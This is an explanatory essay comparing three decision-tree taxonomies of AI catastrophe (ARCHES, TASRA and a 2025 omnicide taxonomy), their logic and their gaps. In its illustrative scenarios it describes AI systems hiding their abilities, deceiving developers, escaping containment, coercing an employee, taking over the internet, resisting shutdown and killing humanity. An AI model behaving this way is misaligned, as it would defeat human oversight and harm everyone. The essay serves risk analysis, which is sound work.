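# Exhaustive decision trees for classifying AI risk: ARCHES, TASRA and the 2025 omnicide taxonomy

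## How a chain of yes-or-no questions can cover every case

An exhaustive decision tree for AI risk is a chain of questions that sorts catastrophes of a given kind involving AI into a small number of categories, called leaves. Each answer either settles the category or leads to the next question. The tree is exhaustive if every possible case ends up in at least one leaf. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has published three of these trees, each with a different co-author.

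Critch wrote the earliest of the three papers, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), with David Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal. They wrote it for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction, and said they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction risk from AI at length. Their tree has four questions and five leaves, and concerns how developers might come to release an AI technology that humanity could not survive.

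The two later papers are for people who doubt that such a thing could happen, or at least want to know how it would. In 2023 leading scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist, replied in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He also made a video with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, in which they called for concrete accounts of the harm. Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell cited that call in *TASRA* (2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". In a forum post also titled *TASRA*, Critch (2023) confirmed that the paper was partly a response to Ng and Bengio. The paper's tree has five questions and six leaves. It covers societal-scale harm,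 meaning harm to a whole society, or to individuals and groups when sufficiently widespread.

Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, say they wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mainly to answer a shorter form of the question, "But how?" Their five categories cover omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They worried that raising such scenarios can feel fantastical or aberrant, even if everyone privately finds them plausible.

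### What the trees owe to fault trees

Critch and Russell took their principle from fault tree analysis, a method that safety engineers use to trace how a system could fail. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed it around 1961, when the US Air Force wanted to evaluate the launch control system of its Minuteman nuclear missiles. The Bell Labs report seems to date from September 1962. Boeing then adopted the method, and the main purpose of its 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* was to calculate the probability that a missile would launch without an order.

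The analyst starts from the unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Logical "gates" connect the causes to the event. An AND gate needs all of its inputs. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates this with a plant that loses all its onsite direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs. In the handbook's example, a valve that should be open can be closed because of a hardware failure, human error or testing.

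Analysts can choose how to divide up the causes. Boeing's engineers split accidental launch into three branches: faults that set off the normal launch sequence, random failures that produce the launch events without the sequence, and combinations of the two. They said this was obviously not the only way to branch, but they liked it for bookkeeping because it let them study large parts of the system separately before studying the interactions.

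A fault tree can miss failures, although Critch and Russell describe it as a way for engineers "to ensure they have covered all possible failures". In their manual for engineers, Vesely and colleagues warned that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those that the analyst judges most credible. Two decades later, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) repeated the warning for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, replacing "credible" with "realistic". If a saboteur closes the valve, for example, the cause is not a hardware failure, an error or a test, and nothing in the OR gate shows the analyst that a branch is missing.

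Critch and Russell borrow only one principle from fault tree practice: if the branches at every node are logically exhaustive, the leaves must cover all possible circumstances. A yes-or-no question meets that condition almost automatically, while an ordinary OR gate may not.

### A small tree, worked through

Suppose a railway wants to classify every train that reaches the terminus more than five minutes late. A clerk goes through three questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

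1. Did the train leave its first station late? If so, the clerk files it under "late start".
2. Did a red signal stop it on the way? If so, "signal stop".
3. Did the driver run it below the scheduled speed? If so, "slow driving".

If all three answers are "no", the clerk files the train under "other".

The first question splits the late trains into "yes" and "not yes". The "yes" trains form one leaf, and the next question splits the rest in the same way. Each question adds one leaf, and the trains that get a "no" every time need a leaf of their own, so a chain of k questions gives k+1 leaves. ARCHES therefore has five categories from four questions, and TASRA has six from five.

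Every late train reaches a leaf. If at least one of its answers is "yes", the first "yes" decides the leaf, and if every answer is "no", the train goes to "other". Counting gives the same result. Three yes-or-no facts can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. "Late start" covers four of these (the other two facts can be anything), "signal stop" covers two, and "slow driving" and "other" cover one each. With k questions, the i-th leaf covers 2^(k−i) combinations and the last leaf covers the remaining one, for a total of 2^k.

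The fixed order also makes the leaves mutually exclusive, meaning that no case falls into more than one. A train that left late and then sat at a red signal fits two of the descriptions, but the clerk files it under "late start" and never reaches the signal question. "Signal stop" in this tree therefore means "left on time, and then a red signal stopped it". If the railway moves the signal question to the top, the same train moves to "signal stop", and the share of delays recorded as signal stops goes up although no train has run any differently.

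Critch and Tsimerman state this rule openly. Their five categories can overlap, and to remove the overlap they put each scenario into the earliest category that fits it. In the other two trees the order does the same work without a separate rule, because each question concerns only the cases that the earlier ones have left over. (In ARCHES a "yes" ends the chain, as with the trains. In TASRA it is a "no" that does so. The logic is the same.)

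A chain of yes-or-no questions can cover every case only if each question applies to every case that reaches it and has a definite answer in each one.

If the railway buys some driverless trains, the question "Did the driver run the train too slowly?" assumes a driver who doesn't exist. The clerk can treat this as "not yes" and file the train under "other", so the tree still covers it. But that leaf now mixes trains whose drivers kept to the scheduled speed with trains that had no driver, and anyone who reads it as a record of blameless drivers will be misled. Vague questions cause a different problem. If a train dipped below the scheduled speed for ten seconds, one clerk may answer "yes" and another "no", so the same train could go in either of two categories even though both clerks followed the tree. The railway can fix that with a threshold and a speedometer. It is much less clear how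 to measure what the creators of an AI system expected.

Critch and Russell's objection to an earlier classification shows why each question must apply. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the sources of dangerous AI by whether the danger arose on purpose, by mistake or from the system's environment, and by whether it arose before or after deployment. Critch and Russell judged this non-exhaustive because it presumed that a system's creators share a single intention. When systems built by different people for different ends interact, there may be no single intent, and then a question about the creator's intent has no answer.

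The TASRA tree first asks whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is none, the case is Type 1. Only cases with an identifiable creator go on to the questions about what that creator expected and intended. Critch and Russell call Type 1 a hedge, in case the other five types do not cover everything. Critch and Krueger had also started this way three years earlier. Their first question removes the cases in which no single team was primarily responsible, so the later questions can assume there was one.

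### Lists and probabilities

People usually classify risks by listing the known ones. Even a long, careful list can omit something without looking incomplete, as the list of reasons for a closed valve omits sabotage. A tree cannot have such a gap, because every case, including one nobody thought of, goes to one of its leaves.

This coverage is weaker than it sounds. If cows wander onto the line and delay a train that left on time, the railway's tree classifies the delay as "other", provided that no signal stopped the train and the driver was not running slowly. The tree covers the case even if nobody had thought of cows, but it would not have led anybody to put up a fence.

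A tree also doesn't show how likely each case is. The root of the TASRA tree is the condition that AI technology has precipitated harm at a societal scale, so every case in it is one where the harm has already happened. A railway could use its records to calculate each leaf's share of late trains. If half of them started late, and red signals stopped a fifth of the others, then "signal stop" accounts for a tenth of the total (0.5 × 0.2). There are no records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate such shares, and even if there were, the shares would not give the probability that a catastrophe occurs at all.

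Fault trees go further here, although Vesely and colleagues insist that a fault tree is in itself a qualitative model, which an analyst may or may not go on to quantify. Take the plant with its two generators and a battery. If each of the three is out of action one day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, the plant will be without onsite direct-current power about one day in a million. That is the calculation that Boeing wanted for its missiles, with far more branches. (Having a number did not always help. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back came out so low that it put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.)

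Engineering fault trees were applied to AI before Critch's decision trees were. The tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) has a catastrophe as its top event. Below it are events, such as an attempt to build a "seed AI" that could then improve itself, and conditions, such as whether some technology is in place to keep the AI safe. The approach has not become dominant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes work on catastrophic AI risk as handling uncertainty mostly through narrative and multiple scenarios, with little explicit probability. Critch's papers fit that description. Critch and Russell illustrate several of their types with short stories. Critch and Tsimerman do the same, and add that they do not regard the events in their stories as inevitable. Critch and Krueger say that their primary goal was not to argue that an existential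 catastrophe is likely.

### Why exhaustiveness is not enough

It is easy to build an exhaustive tree that is worthless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting all harms from AI by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. The question always has a definite answer, and every harm falls into exactly one of the two leaves, but we learn nothing about AI from sorting harms this way.

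They therefore propose a separate test, that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. The railway's tree does reasonably well on interventions because most of its leaves show who could act. Dispatchers can address late starts, signal operators can address signal stops, and driver trainers can address slow driving, though "Other" doesn't identify anyone. A tree could plausibly help reveal new risks when one of its leaves has no known example, since someone then has to find a case that belongs there or explain why none could exist. Critch seems to have had a similar use in mind. In his forum post, he hoped that the paper would make a good case for "logically exhaustive arguments" as a way to identify risks. He also observed that people outside LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place, often do not assume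 that the approach has value.

Neither half of the test requires exhaustiveness, so a plain list could pass it. Critch and Russell more or less concede this when they call Yampolskiy's classification useful but incomplete. A tree's value has to come from its choice of questions. For TASRA, they chose questions about accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They chose these because the answers bear on where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work.

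## Unstoppable AI and the errors of its developers: the ARCHES tree

The ARCHES tree classifies cases by what the builders of a fatal technology knew about it and whether they meant to release it. It covers only "MPAI deployment events", not every way in which AI could kill people, and identifying those events requires a few definitions.

### What counts as unstoppable

An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in ways that are at least as significant as humanity's entire impact so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse, even if everyone suddenly agreed to try. Steering the transformation in a different direction does not count as stopping it.

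The clause about everyone agreeing excludes a lot. People have found it very hard to give up fossil fuels, but they could stop burning them if everyone agreed to. An AI industry that people could stop in the same way would not be prepotent, however much damage it was doing. It might still be "transformative AI", a term from the funder Open Philanthropy that roughly matches the first condition alone.

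The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Unlike "prepotent", the word describes what a system can do rather than what would happen if someone deployed it. Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because a system could threaten human survival with far fewer abilities. They also think that Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to depend on its resembling a rational agent.

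They suggest three capabilities that might each be enough for prepotence:

- Technological autonomy means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research. Such a system might build prepotent systems, or expand its own activities until humans could no more resist than other animals can resist human industry.
- Replication speed means copying itself and using up resources too fast for civilization to intervene. A virus can kill a large animal this way without being more intelligent than the animal. It only has to get past the immune system.
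- Social acumen means manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. The paper's comparison is the Holocaust, which it attributes in large part to one man's influential words at a time of geopolitical unrest.

The last comparison is the weakest, because other countries defeated Hitler. His career shows how much harm persuasion can do, but not that persuasion can make anything impossible for humans to stop.

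On his web page for ARCHES, Critch calls prepotence "weaker than human-level AI, AGI [artificial general intelligence], or superintelligence". It is weaker in the sense that it may require fewer abilities, but not in the sense that every human-level AI is prepotent. A human-level program on one computer that anybody can unplug is not. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an essay from 2020, says prepotence may be more useful than superintelligence for analyzing these risks, and asks whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent is a meaningful concept. It is meaningful under the definition, because a superintelligent system that reliably shut down whenever people asked would fail the second condition, though whether anyone could build such a system is a separate question.

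If a worldwide ban on prepotent AI had to hold forever, the machinery that enforced it might itself be prepotent. This problem arises only if the enforcement is automated and irrevocable, because humanity could stop a treaty by unanimously repealing it.

### From unstoppable to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger define "misaligned prepotent AI" (MPAI) as AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They count any such AI as prepotent, presumably because people who could stop the change could also survive it. Their use of "misaligned" is much narrower than the usual one, which describes a system that fails to act on somebody's values. A prepotent system that kept everyone alive and miserable would not be MPAI. They drew the line at survival because people can agree on it more easily than on what benefits humanity.

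ARCHES leaves open what it means, in this definition, to "bring about" those conditions. If one AI system builds another that makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is unclear whether the first brought that about. ARCHES concedes in a footnote that any scientific claim about safety will have to settle this.

An MPAI deployment event happens either when someone deploys an MPAI technology or when a technology already in use becomes MPAI. A system could therefore be harmless when deployed, then become transformative, then prepotent, and finally MPAI. Humans can't stop the transformation once the system is prepotent, though they may still be able to channel it, but once it is MPAI they can no longer prevent their extinction. A technology could become MPAI without changing itself. For example, if a war destroyed enough of humanity's resources, people might become too weak to control or survive a technology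 that they could have controlled or survived before.

### The Human Fragility Argument

It doesn't follow from the definition that prepotent AI would kill everyone. For that, Critch and Krueger offer what they call the Human Fragility Argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Humans could not survive in most of the states that the Earth might come to be in.
2. A prepotent AI would change the Earth globally, and humans could not stop or reverse the change.
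3. So if nobody makes any effort to render a prepotent AI safe, deploying it will probably lead to a state that humans cannot survive.
4. More and better coordinated effort would reduce the risk, but without a rigorous theory of global human safety it is hard to know by how much.

The first premise seems sound. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperature, pressure and radiation within narrow limits. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. The second premise is just the definition of prepotence.

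The step to the third is much harder to justify. ARCHES argues for it partly on the grounds that the Earth could become uninhabitable in many ways, and any one of them would be enough, even if each may be unlikely. Suppose there are ten conditions for survival, and each independently has a 90% chance of staying within its limits. The probability that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, the probability rises to about 90%. So the conclusion depends heavily on how likely a prepotent AI is to disturb each condition, and we can't learn that by counting possible states of the Earth.

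ARCHES also compares an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers don't pick AI systems at random. Most strings of characters are gibberish, yet a hasty, unproofread message is usually readable because its writer was trying to say something. Developers who ignored safety would still be building a system for some purpose, starting from a habitable Earth, and probably for customers who need it to stay habitable.

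The better version of the argument relies on time. If a system keeps transforming the planet and nothing keeps it within the limits that humans need, it could eventually cross one of them as a side effect, even if its first changes were harmless. Nobody could stop it once the trouble became visible. This version still assumes that the transformation continues rather than settling into something tolerable, but it doesn't need the comparison with random planets.

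Critch and Krueger admit that the size of the risk depends on how the technology comes about. They treat this as a question about the distribution from which the prepotent AI "would be drawn", which depends on how much humanity does to constrain AI development, and they don't try to answer it. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" would predict catastrophic failure by default if AI turned the world into a tightly coupled complex system, while research on highly reliable organizations suggests that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Real developers usually make some effort at safety, so the most important case lies between these extremes, and the argument doesn't estimate the risk there.

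CHAI, the Berkeley center where Critch worked, went further in its 2020 announcement of ARCHES and called the existential threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable". Critch's practical conclusion, in an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, was "don't make prepotent AI." Most of the doubts about the third step don't undermine that advice. If nobody can say how likely a prepotent system is to be fatal, and nobody could correct the mistake, it makes sense to ask, as ARCHES does, why one wouldn't build beneficial AI that people can stop.

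### Four questions about the developers

Every MPAI deployment event then goes through the following questions, and stops at the first "yes":

1. Was there no single development team primarily responsible for the technology? If so, it is Type 1a, uncoordinated development.
2. Did the team fail to recognize in time that the technology was or would become prepotent? If so, it is Type 1b, unrecognized prepotence.
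3. Did the team fail to recognize in time that it was or would become misaligned? If so, it is Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment.
4. Did the deployment event occur without the team's voluntary permission? If so, it is Type 1d, involuntary deployment. If not, it is Type 1e, voluntary deployment.

To illustrate uncoordinated development, Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A deploys a powerful system to manage an online service for machine learning development. The system isn't prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent, although nobody has tried to make the combination safe.

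ARCHES says one could argue that neither group was *solely* responsible. But the question in the tree is whether any team was *primarily* responsible, and there is a decent case that Group A was, since it built and deployed the system that went wrong. The event would then move to unrecognized prepotence. If the test were sole responsibility, Type 1a would include nearly everything, because almost all AI developers build on other people's published work.

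To prevent uncoordinated development, ARCHES calls for well-respected assessments of whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could be combined into MPAI. Without them, the world might accumulate a kind of "AI pollution". It is unclear whether anyone could make such an assessment without knowing most of how to build MPAI.

Unrecognized prepotence can arise before deployment, when a team misjudges what it has built, or afterwards, when a system grows more powerful than the team expected. Either way, the team has designed its safety measures for a less powerful system. The remedy would be a rigorous scientific theory of when a system is or might become prepotent. It would have to account for systems that hide their abilities, perhaps because developers have unwittingly selected for systems that don't look dangerous.

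In the paper's example of unrecognized misalignment, a team knows or suspects that its system is prepotent, hopes to use it for some permanent good, and overestimates how well aligned it is. To address this risk, Critch and Krueger call for a scientific discipline of aligning powerful systems and detecting misalignment, including in systems that deceive people about it.

Suppose a team puts the chance of misalignment at 10%, deploys the system anyway, and the system turns out to be misaligned. If recognizing misalignment requires believing the system is misaligned, the case is Type 1c and the remedy is better science. If suspicion is enough, the case is Type 1e and the remedy is to stop such people from deploying AI. ARCHES doesn't set a threshold for recognition. Its main example of involuntary deployment involves a team that only *suspects* its technology is prepotent and misaligned, which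 implies that suspicion counts. On that reading, an otherwise well-meaning company that took a known risk would be classified as Type 1e, the same type as terrorists.

In that example of involuntary deployment, security measures fail while the team is studying the dangerous technology. Someone on the team might release it by accident, hackers or soldiers might take it, or a running copy might acquire the goal of being deployed and escape. Type 1d also includes systems that become MPAI after deployment through changes that the developers foresaw but didn't intend and couldn't prevent. If they didn't foresee the change, an earlier question in the tree already covers the case. To prevent Type 1d, ARCHES proposes measures to help well-meaning developers recognize and block harmful uses of their inventions.

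Voluntary deployment could come from people who don't care whether humanity survives, from a military or terrorist group hoping to threaten its enemies, or from developers persuaded by a confusing moral argument, possibly one produced by an AI system. To prevent it, society would have to keep misguided people from building and deploying such technology. Some of the same measures would protect against theft.

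### A second tier, and some omissions

These five types make up the paper's first tier. This is the only tier that Critch and Krueger claim is exhaustive, and they claim it only for MPAI deployment events. A second tier, which they say is incomplete, lists social conditions that make these events more likely.

ARCHES names four conditions, including unsafe development races, economic displacement and human enfeeblement. In an unsafe development race, competing teams neglect safety to get ahead. This could raise the risk of every type in the first tier, including voluntary deployment if one of the competitors is a desperate military group. Economic displacement would leave most people without the bargaining power to insist on their own survival, and at the extreme would lead to uncoordinated development. Human enfeeblement means that people become mentally or physically weaker as AI does more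 for them, and then mismanage dangerous technology. ARCHES suggests monitoring attributes such as attention span, numeracy and literacy to catch enfeeblement early.

The fourth condition is that people stop being able to discuss extinction risk from AI properly. False alarms, party politics, secrecy about dangerous information and the association with science fiction could contribute. Critch and Krueger proposed no technical research for this, but thought social science might help.

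ARCHES also sets aside some outcomes entirely. One is "hazardous deliverables", its term for weapons or other dangerous technologies that AI helps people develop. Another is a future in which humans survive but do badly, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe if the loss were severe and permanent enough. ARCHES also mentions "willful" extinction, which humans could have prevented at every point but didn't. "Willful" seems the wrong word if people wanted to prevent it but could not agree on how.

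### Twenty-nine research directions

One might expect the research agenda to follow from the tree, with some projects for each leaf. It doesn't. Critch and Krueger arrange their 29 directions by how many human stakeholders delegate a task to how many AI systems, where a well-organized institution can count as one stakeholder. Within each arrangement they separate comprehension (understanding what a system will do), instruction (conveying what it should do) and control (keeping or regaining control when the other two fail). The directions are distributed as follows:

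| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one AI system | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| One human, several AI systems | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Several humans, one AI system | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Several humans, several AI systems | 1 | 1 | 2 |

ARCHES does use the tree to explain what individual research directions are for. Transparency research, for example, could reduce unrecognized prepotence and misalignment by letting developers inspect a system before deployment. It could also reduce involuntary deployment if it helped them inspect AI-dependent security infrastructure. But if developers train systems to give explanations that merely convince people, the same research could make all three risks worse. Another direction is calibrated confidence, which means that about 90% of the statements a system rates as 90% likely turn out to be true. Developers could ask a calibrated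 system how likely another AI is to be aligned.

One research direction can therefore help with the risks in several leaves, and it can also make those same risks worse. This is a reasonable excuse for not organizing the agenda by leaf, but it gives the reader no sense of where to start, and ARCHES explicitly declines to rank the directions.

Critch did have a view about where the danger lay. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that interviewed him about ARCHES for its podcast, reports that he saw the most likely source of existential risk in the side effects of many AI systems and stakeholders competing with one another. Only four of the 29 directions are specifically about several humans and several systems. (The count is a little misleading, because the paper lists each direction in the earliest place where it is relevant.)

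In a later forum post, Critch rated ten existing research areas for how much they help prevent existential catastrophe, and called the scores "entirely subjective". He defined existential catastrophe more broadly than ARCHES did, including outcomes morally comparable to extinction. Interpretability, which aims to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people, and accountability in machine learning each got 8 out of 10. Computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine individual preferences into group decisions, got 7. Preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, got 1, as did work on making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions.

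The low score for preference learning is surprising, since it is one of the 29 directions and would seem to help with unrecognized misalignment on the tree. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. He similarly complained that alignment research in general lets companies deploy a system widely once it does what a customer wants, which leaves society less time to negotiate treaties on its use. He preferred research showing that AI companies could technically meet demands that governments and the public might later make, so that the companies can't dismiss those demands as impossible.

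These ratings are open to two fairly strong objections. First, companies may have good reasons to make AI that usually does what customers want, but still not make it reliable enough, or soon enough, to avoid a catastrophe. Second, governments and regulators already work on harms for which no single company is to blame, and have often dealt with them without much help from technical research. Someone could hold both objections and still accept all five leaves, because the disagreement is about which failures are likely and who will work on them anyway.

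## Accountability, expectation and intent: the TASRA tree and its 2025 successor

The ARCHES questions apply only to technology that humans can neither stop nor survive. The TASRA tree covers any societal-scale harm, from a stock market crash to the end of humanity, and sorts cases by who created the technology and what they expected and intended.

### Six types of harm and their remedies

Critch and Russell ask five questions in a fixed order, and the first "no" determines the type. The examples in the table are theirs, and several come from short stories they wrote for the paper.

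| Question | Type | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | If not, Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many companies interact and cause the "flash crash" of 2010 | Regulate algorithms like food and drugs, and oversee their interactions worldwide |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | If not, Type 2: bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks | Professional standards, and systems that predict and limit their own impact |
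| Do the creators expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | If not, Type 3: worse than expected | An email assistant gets better feedback when it makes users nervous, and people come to distrust each other | Systems that learn what people want and take the rest of society into account |
| Do the creators intend it to harm anyone? | If not, Type 4: willful indifference | A company's software gains users by making them cause problems for each other, and the company carries on | Audits, industry norms, and AI that people can interpret |
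| Are the creators primarily state actors? | If not, Type 5: criminal weaponization | Someone repurposes delivery-drone software to carry explosives | Software that resists tampering |
| (the same question) | If so, Type 6: state weaponization | Drone warfare escalates into mass killing | AI that helps states negotiate and share control of powerful systems |

To catch Type 1 harms, companies would report their use of computing power much as they already report their use of money or controlled substances. For example, Critch and Russell cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, to require reports on computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. Auditing companies individually wouldn't be enough, because every firm in the flash crash might have passed an audit. Some institution would also have to monitor how the companies' algorithms interact.

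One remedy for Type 2 is "scope sensitivity", which means that a system should act more cautiously the more copies of it are running. Each copy therefore needs a rough idea of how many others there are. A chatbot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives that person a nice walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park becomes unbearably crowded.

For Type 3, the main proposal is the "assistance game", in which an AI system tries to serve a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person's behavior. The system has little reason to deceive the person, because that would distort what it learns about those preferences. Critch and Russell say this helps only partly. Designers can specify the game wrongly, and its simplest version ignores the possibility that the technology will change what people want. The simplest version also includes only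 the system and its user, while a realistic one would need at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society.

The remedy for Type 5 is program obfuscation. Suppose a firm wants to release a tool that describes pictures but refuses to describe pictures of people. It can put a filter in front of the tool, but a hacker could remove the filter. Obfuscation scrambles the code so that the program behaves exactly as before but nobody can separate the filter from the tool. In 2023, the obfuscation methods backed by rigorous theory were too inefficient to be practical.

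Critch and Russell admit that their idea for Type 6, using AI to make war less attractive, may be a long shot. They also warn that an AI mediator may be able to close a deal by proposing a plan that looks good to both sides but is bad for one of them. The same thing happens in a bet, where both parties like the odds and one of them is wrong.

### Who intended to kill

Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 taxonomy classifies omnicide mainly by whether there was an intent to kill. Omnicide without that intent is classed as unintentional, and the rest is divided by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI held the intent. In the story about individuals, for example, terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until they have worked out all the problems, then carry it out.

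Several parties can intend to kill at once. If a government and its AI system both do, the first-match rule puts the case under states because that category comes earlier. The AI category therefore contains only cases where an AI system intends to kill and no human intends omnicide.

The taxonomy also borrows transferred intent from criminal law. If a man shoots at one person and kills another by mistake, the law can treat the killing as intentional. Similarly, an omnicide can count as intentional if somebody meant to kill some people and the killing spread to everyone. Without transferred intent, a world war that ended in extinction would usually count as unintentional, since few governments want to kill their own populations.

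Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI shows that these rules can be hard to apply. A social media company's AI obtains the code of a more general system by bribing and frightening an employee of another company. The two systems take over the internet, and a large part of humanity dies in a war between those who accept the systems' rule and those who don't. Later the AI systems kill the survivors, whom they no longer need.

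Many people in that war presumably meant to kill. If their intent counts as intent for the whole omnicide, the first-match rule puts the story under a human category. Critch and Tsimerman put it under AI, which seems sensible because the extermination came later and no human wanted it. But this requires deciding where one killing ends and another begins, and neither rule includes a way to do that.

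The split between intentional and unintentional omnicide is exhaustive by logic, because either there was an intent to kill or there wasn't. The list of those who might hold the intent is exhaustive only if it leaves no one out. It looks fairly safe, since "individuals" covers any human whom the earlier categories miss. The most plausible gap is a company, like some in the AI story, where AI systems make the decisions and human employees carry them out. If such a company followed a plan that killed people, and no employee and no single AI system had the whole plan in mind, it would be hard to say who held the intent, or whether there was one. Classifying the company as an institution would probably solve this. An "other" category would make the list exhaustive but wouldn't identify who needs to be stopped.

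The taxonomy has two larger limitations. It covers only killing, so it leaves out futures in which everyone is alive but powerless, as well as most of the harms in the TASRA stories. It also proposes no remedies. Critch and Tsimerman say that different cases call for different preventive measures, but they leave those for other work.

### One case in three trees

Suppose a company builds an AI system to run hospitals and drug research worldwide. The company knows that nobody will be able to switch it off, and is confident it will do a great deal of good. The system develops goals of its own, concludes that people might get in its way, and kills everyone.

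In ARCHES this is Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment, because there was a single team, which recognized that the system was prepotent (roughly, unstoppable) but not that it was misaligned. In TASRA it is Type 3, because the creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk. In the 2025 taxonomy it is intentional omnicide by AI.

If the AI doesn't want to kill anybody but its factories use up the oxygen, the classification stays the same in ARCHES and TASRA but becomes unintentional in the 2025 taxonomy. If instead the AI wants to kill people, as in the original case, but the company thought it was releasing a modest product, the case becomes unrecognized prepotence in ARCHES and Type 2 in TASRA. The 2025 classification is the same as in the original case because it doesn't depend on what the developers believed.

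TASRA therefore puts an AI that sets out to kill everyone in the same category as an email assistant that makes people touchy. Critch and Russell say that Types 2 to 6 concern the creators' intentions and how well the technology serves them. The AI's own aims don't affect the classification. This is reasonable for deciding what developers should have checked before release, since both companies failed to notice what their system had learned. It is less helpful to people who have to respond once the harm has begun, because an AI that is trying to kill them may resist being switched off in ways that a badly designed factory won't.

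The other ARCHES types match TASRA less neatly:

- Uncoordinated development corresponds to Type 1. (The TASRA story of a "production web" of automated companies is an example of both.)
- Unrecognized prepotence is usually Type 2, but it becomes Type 3 if the team expected a major impact that people could still stop.
- Involuntary deployment has no clear counterpart. Critch and Russell mention a lab leak under Type 2, and a team that keeps its system locked up may indeed expect it to have no impact. But if the team is studying the system because it might be deadly, one could also say that it expects a substantial risk. That leads to "willful indifference", an odd description of people who are trying to prevent a disaster.
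- Voluntary deployment is Type 4 if the developers don't care about human survival, Type 5 if they are terrorists and Type 6 if they are a military.

### Who counts as the creator

TASRA's first question is about who created the technology, but Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as covering cases where nobody is uniquely accountable for its "creation or use". In one of their Type 1 stories, scientists develop and publicly release an algorithm that predicts people's behavior. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft, and police using the same algorithm arrest more of the unemployed, which makes the predictions come true. A single group of scientists seems to have created the algorithm, so the answer to the first question, read literally, should be "yes", and the case should move on to Type 2 or 3. It belongs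 in Type 1 only if the employers and police who use the algorithm count as well.

The drone example has the opposite problem. A well-meaning firm writes software for delivery drones, and a criminal adapts it to carry explosives. If the firm is the creator, it intended no harm, so the case can't be Type 5, where Critch and Russell discuss it. It would be Type 2 or 3, depending on how big an impact the firm expected. Critch and Russell list "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" as an example of Type 2.

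A more precise definition of "creator" can fix most of this. If the creator is whoever gave the technology its harmful form, the criminal who modified the software is its creator and the case is Type 5. But if the criminal modifies nothing and books an ordinary delivery for a parcel with a bomb in it, the definition must also include whoever is primarily accountable for the harmful *use*. This also keeps the arrest algorithm in Type 1, because no unified group was responsible for how everyone used it. The drawback is that the questions no longer cover the firm, although only the firm can carry out obfuscation, the remedy for Type 5.

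Two older classifications deal with this more easily. In ARCHES, theft by hackers or terrorists is a form of involuntary deployment, and the question is still about the well-meaning developers. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) has a category for systems that someone deliberately makes dangerous after deployment. One of his examples is a hacker who flips a sign in the goal of a cancer-curing system, so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible. Unlike Critch and Russell's questions, his classification, despite its gaps, separates the person who built the system from the person who corrupted it.

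Microsoft's chatbot Tay made even Critch and Russell hesitate. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, and withdrew it within a day after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. In a footnote, Critch and Russell say that Tay might be Type 3, since Microsoft meant it to interact with the whole of society, "or perhaps Type 5". (It is doubtful whether the harm was large enough for the tree at all.)

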